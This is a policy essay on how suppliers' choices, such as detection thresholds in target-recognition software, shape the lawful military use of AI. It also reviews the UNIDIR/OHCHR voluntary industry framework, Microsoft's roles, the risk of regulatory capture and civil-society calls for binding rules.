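Much of how a system behaves in war is determined before an army buys it. In *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list choices by suppliers that affect whether an army can use a system lawfully. Suppliers select the training data, decide how much the system does on its own, and choose the tests. They also set the decision threshold, the point at which the software classifies something as a target.

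An invented example shows how much can depend on that threshold. A firm sells software that looks for armoured vehicles in drone video and scores every object from 0 to 100. The firm tests it on 100 armoured vehicles and 900 tractors, lorries and cars. With the threshold at 60, the software finds 97 of the armoured vehicles but also flags 45 civilian ones. At 80, it finds 85 armoured vehicles and flags 9 civilian ones. The firm chooses 80 and can truthfully tell the army that nine alerts in ten were correct.

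The army then uses the software in a farming valley where only 10 of 1,000 objects are armoured vehicles. With the same error rates, it finds eight or nine of them and flags about ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. The firm has not lied, but an officer who remembers the sales figure will trust the alerts far too much. The engineers who chose the test objects were in the best position to warn him.

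### The industry framework

In February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) announced a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain at the REAIM summit in Coruña. UNIDIR describes it as a set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies. The framework is also meant to show governments what responsible procurement looks like.

In February, UNIDIR and OHCHR launched a process to draft the framework, not a finished text. UNIDIR (2026) wrote after the summit that the framework "sets out" guidelines, but in the same article it appealed for collaborators to help develop them. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that UN representatives had given the go-ahead for work on a catalogue of voluntary measures. In June, Afina and Mannsperger (2026), in *Benchmark I*, still called the framework a project, to be developed with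 OHCHR and in consultation with companies and governments. In October, Khotcholava (2026) argued on UNIDIR's website, in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, that states need such a framework.

The drafters plan to build on international law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in 2011. Under these principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have asked UNIDIR not to list them, so the public cannot know whether a major arms manufacturer is taking part. Contributing does not imply endorsement or commitment.

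Before the launch, UNIDIR and OHCHR also met companies privately to discuss misuse, gaps in testing and priorities for governance. They used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Firms may speak more openly about failures on those terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company argued for stricter or weaker rules.

UNIDIR's public description covers a system's whole life, from design, data and testing to deployment and later support, but does not specify duties for any stage. Persi Paoli and Afina's note supplies some of these duties from the buyer's point of view. The table applies their proposals to the firm with the target-recognition software.

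| Stage | What the firm decides | What the army could require |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The threshold, and whether the software only alerts an operator or also passes targets to a weapon | A review of the plan by lawyers, ethicists and experienced officers |
| Data | Which vehicles, landscapes and seasons the training pictures show | Records of the data, and tests for bias |
| Testing | Which conditions to try, and which failures to report | Realistic trials, including deliberate attempts to fool the software |
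| Deployment | What the manual tells operators about errors | A procedure for checking each alert, and a log of what the system did |
| Updates | When to change the software | A record of every update and of performance afterwards |
| Resale or retirement | How long to support old versions | Security checks and retraining before another army receives the system |

Updates are easy to overlook. Suppose that a year after delivery the firm updates the software to find tanks under camouflage nets, but the new version also mistakes farm machinery under tarpaulins for tanks. The update arrives overnight, although the army spent months testing the original. If the contract makes the firm repeat the trials, soldiers can discover on a test range an error they might otherwise discover in combat.

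A firm that had joined a voluntary framework might warn its customer about such a change, but nobody could punish it for staying silent. Under a contract, the army could withhold payment. The framework may therefore be most useful as a source of contract clauses. In a report on military procurement, SIPRI similarly urged states to publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI.

The army still needs people who can check what the firm tells it. Bruun and Goussac found that the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Lockheed Martin hardly mention the laws of war. They warn states not to rely on suppliers to make a system lawful, because the same software may be lawful in one place but not another, and because the laws of war bind states primarily. In the farming valley, an army with its own test pictures could have worked out the real error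 rate before anyone acted on an alert.

Persi Paoli and Afina agree that legal responsibility stays with states and individuals, and add that the military chain of command already provides the structure to avoid an accountability gap. This is convincing when an officer ignores a known warning, but less so when an officer follows every procedure and relies on a threshold that an engineer chose two years earlier. Responsibility is then as divided as it is in a swarm attack.

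### The Roundtable and the March 2025 conference

UNIDIR had involved companies in its work for two years before it announced the framework. In March 2024 it founded the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) with Microsoft at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy. UNIDIR says the first participants came mainly from industry and research, with a few government representatives. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists Persi Paoli among the members. The Roundtable produces ideas and contacts but cannot make rules.

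Afina explained its purpose at a session in June 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). The Roundtable has experts from China, Russia, the United States, Kenya and Ecuador, among other countries, and she hoped it would help overcome distrust between them. She also wanted it to disrupt "monopolies in the hands of the few", an unusual aim for a body that one of the world's largest technology companies helped found. Another speaker, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, raised the difficulty of funding such platforms.

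UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, held in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025, was part of the Roundtable. Gosia Loy, the institute's co-deputy head, said there that it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset in designing the frameworks that will govern AI, Maigné reported for UN News in *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. Her argument fits well with what Persi Paoli said about developers a year later.

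Company speakers were franker about the difficulties than UNIDIR's own texts usually are. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI warned that developers can lose touch with battlefield conditions, where their programming could lead to deaths, and reminded the audience that his company has to make a profit. Michael Karimian of Microsoft said that firms have "a responsibility to share" what they learn, and described his employer's limits on real-time facial recognition by police. Jibu Elias of Mozilla wanted future developers to understand what they are building. Afina and Mannsperger report that he also criticised Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things.

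"We see these systems fail all the time," said David Sully, the head of the London company Advai. Many developers want their systems to be fair, secure and robust, but the existing principles do not explain how to achieve this, and in his view nobody has yet settled what robustness means for an AI system. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting guidelines, because the target-recognition firm could promise "robust" software without committing itself to any error rate.

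Sully, whose company supported the conference, also asked how anyone would police international rules. He once worked for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion leaves forensic traces, but an AI-guided weapon may leave no evidence that AI was involved. He described himself as a big supporter of regulation and called enforcement "the bit nobody wants to address".

Peggy Hicks of OHCHR insisted that people, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University in South Africa wanted universities to protect ethical values as well. Afina and Mannsperger thank Persi Paoli for guiding the conference but attribute no remark about companies to him.

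### When the customer refuses

An army may reject a supplier's limits on how it uses a product. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, asked the Pentagon to guarantee that it would not use the models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. The Pentagon refused and argued that it should be able to use them for any lawful purpose, according to TechRadar's *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*.

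The dispute exposes a weakness in treating purchasing rules as soft law. Persi Paoli and Afina describe how a government can use its buying power to make suppliers more careful. The same power can push a supplier to drop its safeguards, especially if a competitor will sell without them. A voluntary framework might have given Anthropic some public support, but it could not have made the Pentagon agree.

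The Pentagon's position has some merit, though. Elected governments, unlike company managers, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. A firm can also abandon its own limits when its owners or finances change. Rules binding the government itself would solve both problems, but states have so far failed to agree on them.

### Microsoft's several roles

Microsoft helps fund the programme that Persi Paoli led. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) lists it as a funder alongside eight governments, and Afina and Mannsperger list it again in June 2026, alongside six. The company also co-founded the Roundtable and is contributing to the framework. Karimian served in a personal capacity on the jury that reviewed proposals for the 2025 conference. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* also lists him, Persi Paoli and Afina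 as speakers for a UN event at which UNIDIR and Microsoft planned to present the Roundtable together.

Microsoft is helping to write guidelines for companies like itself with UNIDIR, an institute it funds. This does not show that Microsoft has changed any of the text. UNIDIR discloses the funding, and its government donors have interests of their own too. But a donor can influence research without giving instructions, for example if researchers avoid a proposal they expect the donor to dislike.

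SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun, is about this danger. Blanchard and Bruun see clear advantages in involving companies, but warn that it can give them undue influence over norms and standards. They argue that leaving the final decision to states is not enough if officials lack the knowledge to judge what companies tell them. States will hold structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, so they will soon have to decide how much to involve companies. UNIDIR could reduce the doubts about its framework by publishing successive drafts and saying who proposed each change, although some of the firms that prefer anonymity would probably leave.

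### The case for stricter duties

Privacy International, a British charity, wants much more than voluntary guidelines. It addressed the informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva on 17 June 2026, the day Persi Paoli's interview appeared. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and stressed that human rights law already binds states throughout the life of an AI system. It argued that companies should investigate how their military business might harm people's rights and prevent that harm, and that their licences for military customers should include binding rules on personal data. It also wanted companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until effective international safeguards exist.

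Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other signatories make a similar demand in Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. They want AI out of the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Privacy International and UNIDIR both start from the UN Guiding Principles, which do not themselves create legal duties for companies, but they draw different conclusions. Privacy International wants the sales stopped until there are rules. UNIDIR argues that companies already make decisions that can cause harm, that governments need their expertise to turn principles into practice, and that guidelines will be of little use if industry does not take part.

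Some of these proposals are compatible. A government could later turn a voluntary guideline on investigating human rights risks into law, and companies that had helped draft the guideline would find it harder to call the law unworkable. But the target-recognition firm cannot both improve its product for the army and join the moratorium on supplying it. Persi Paoli and Afina clearly expect armies to keep buying such systems, and he has not said publicly whether there is any military AI that a company should refuse to build.
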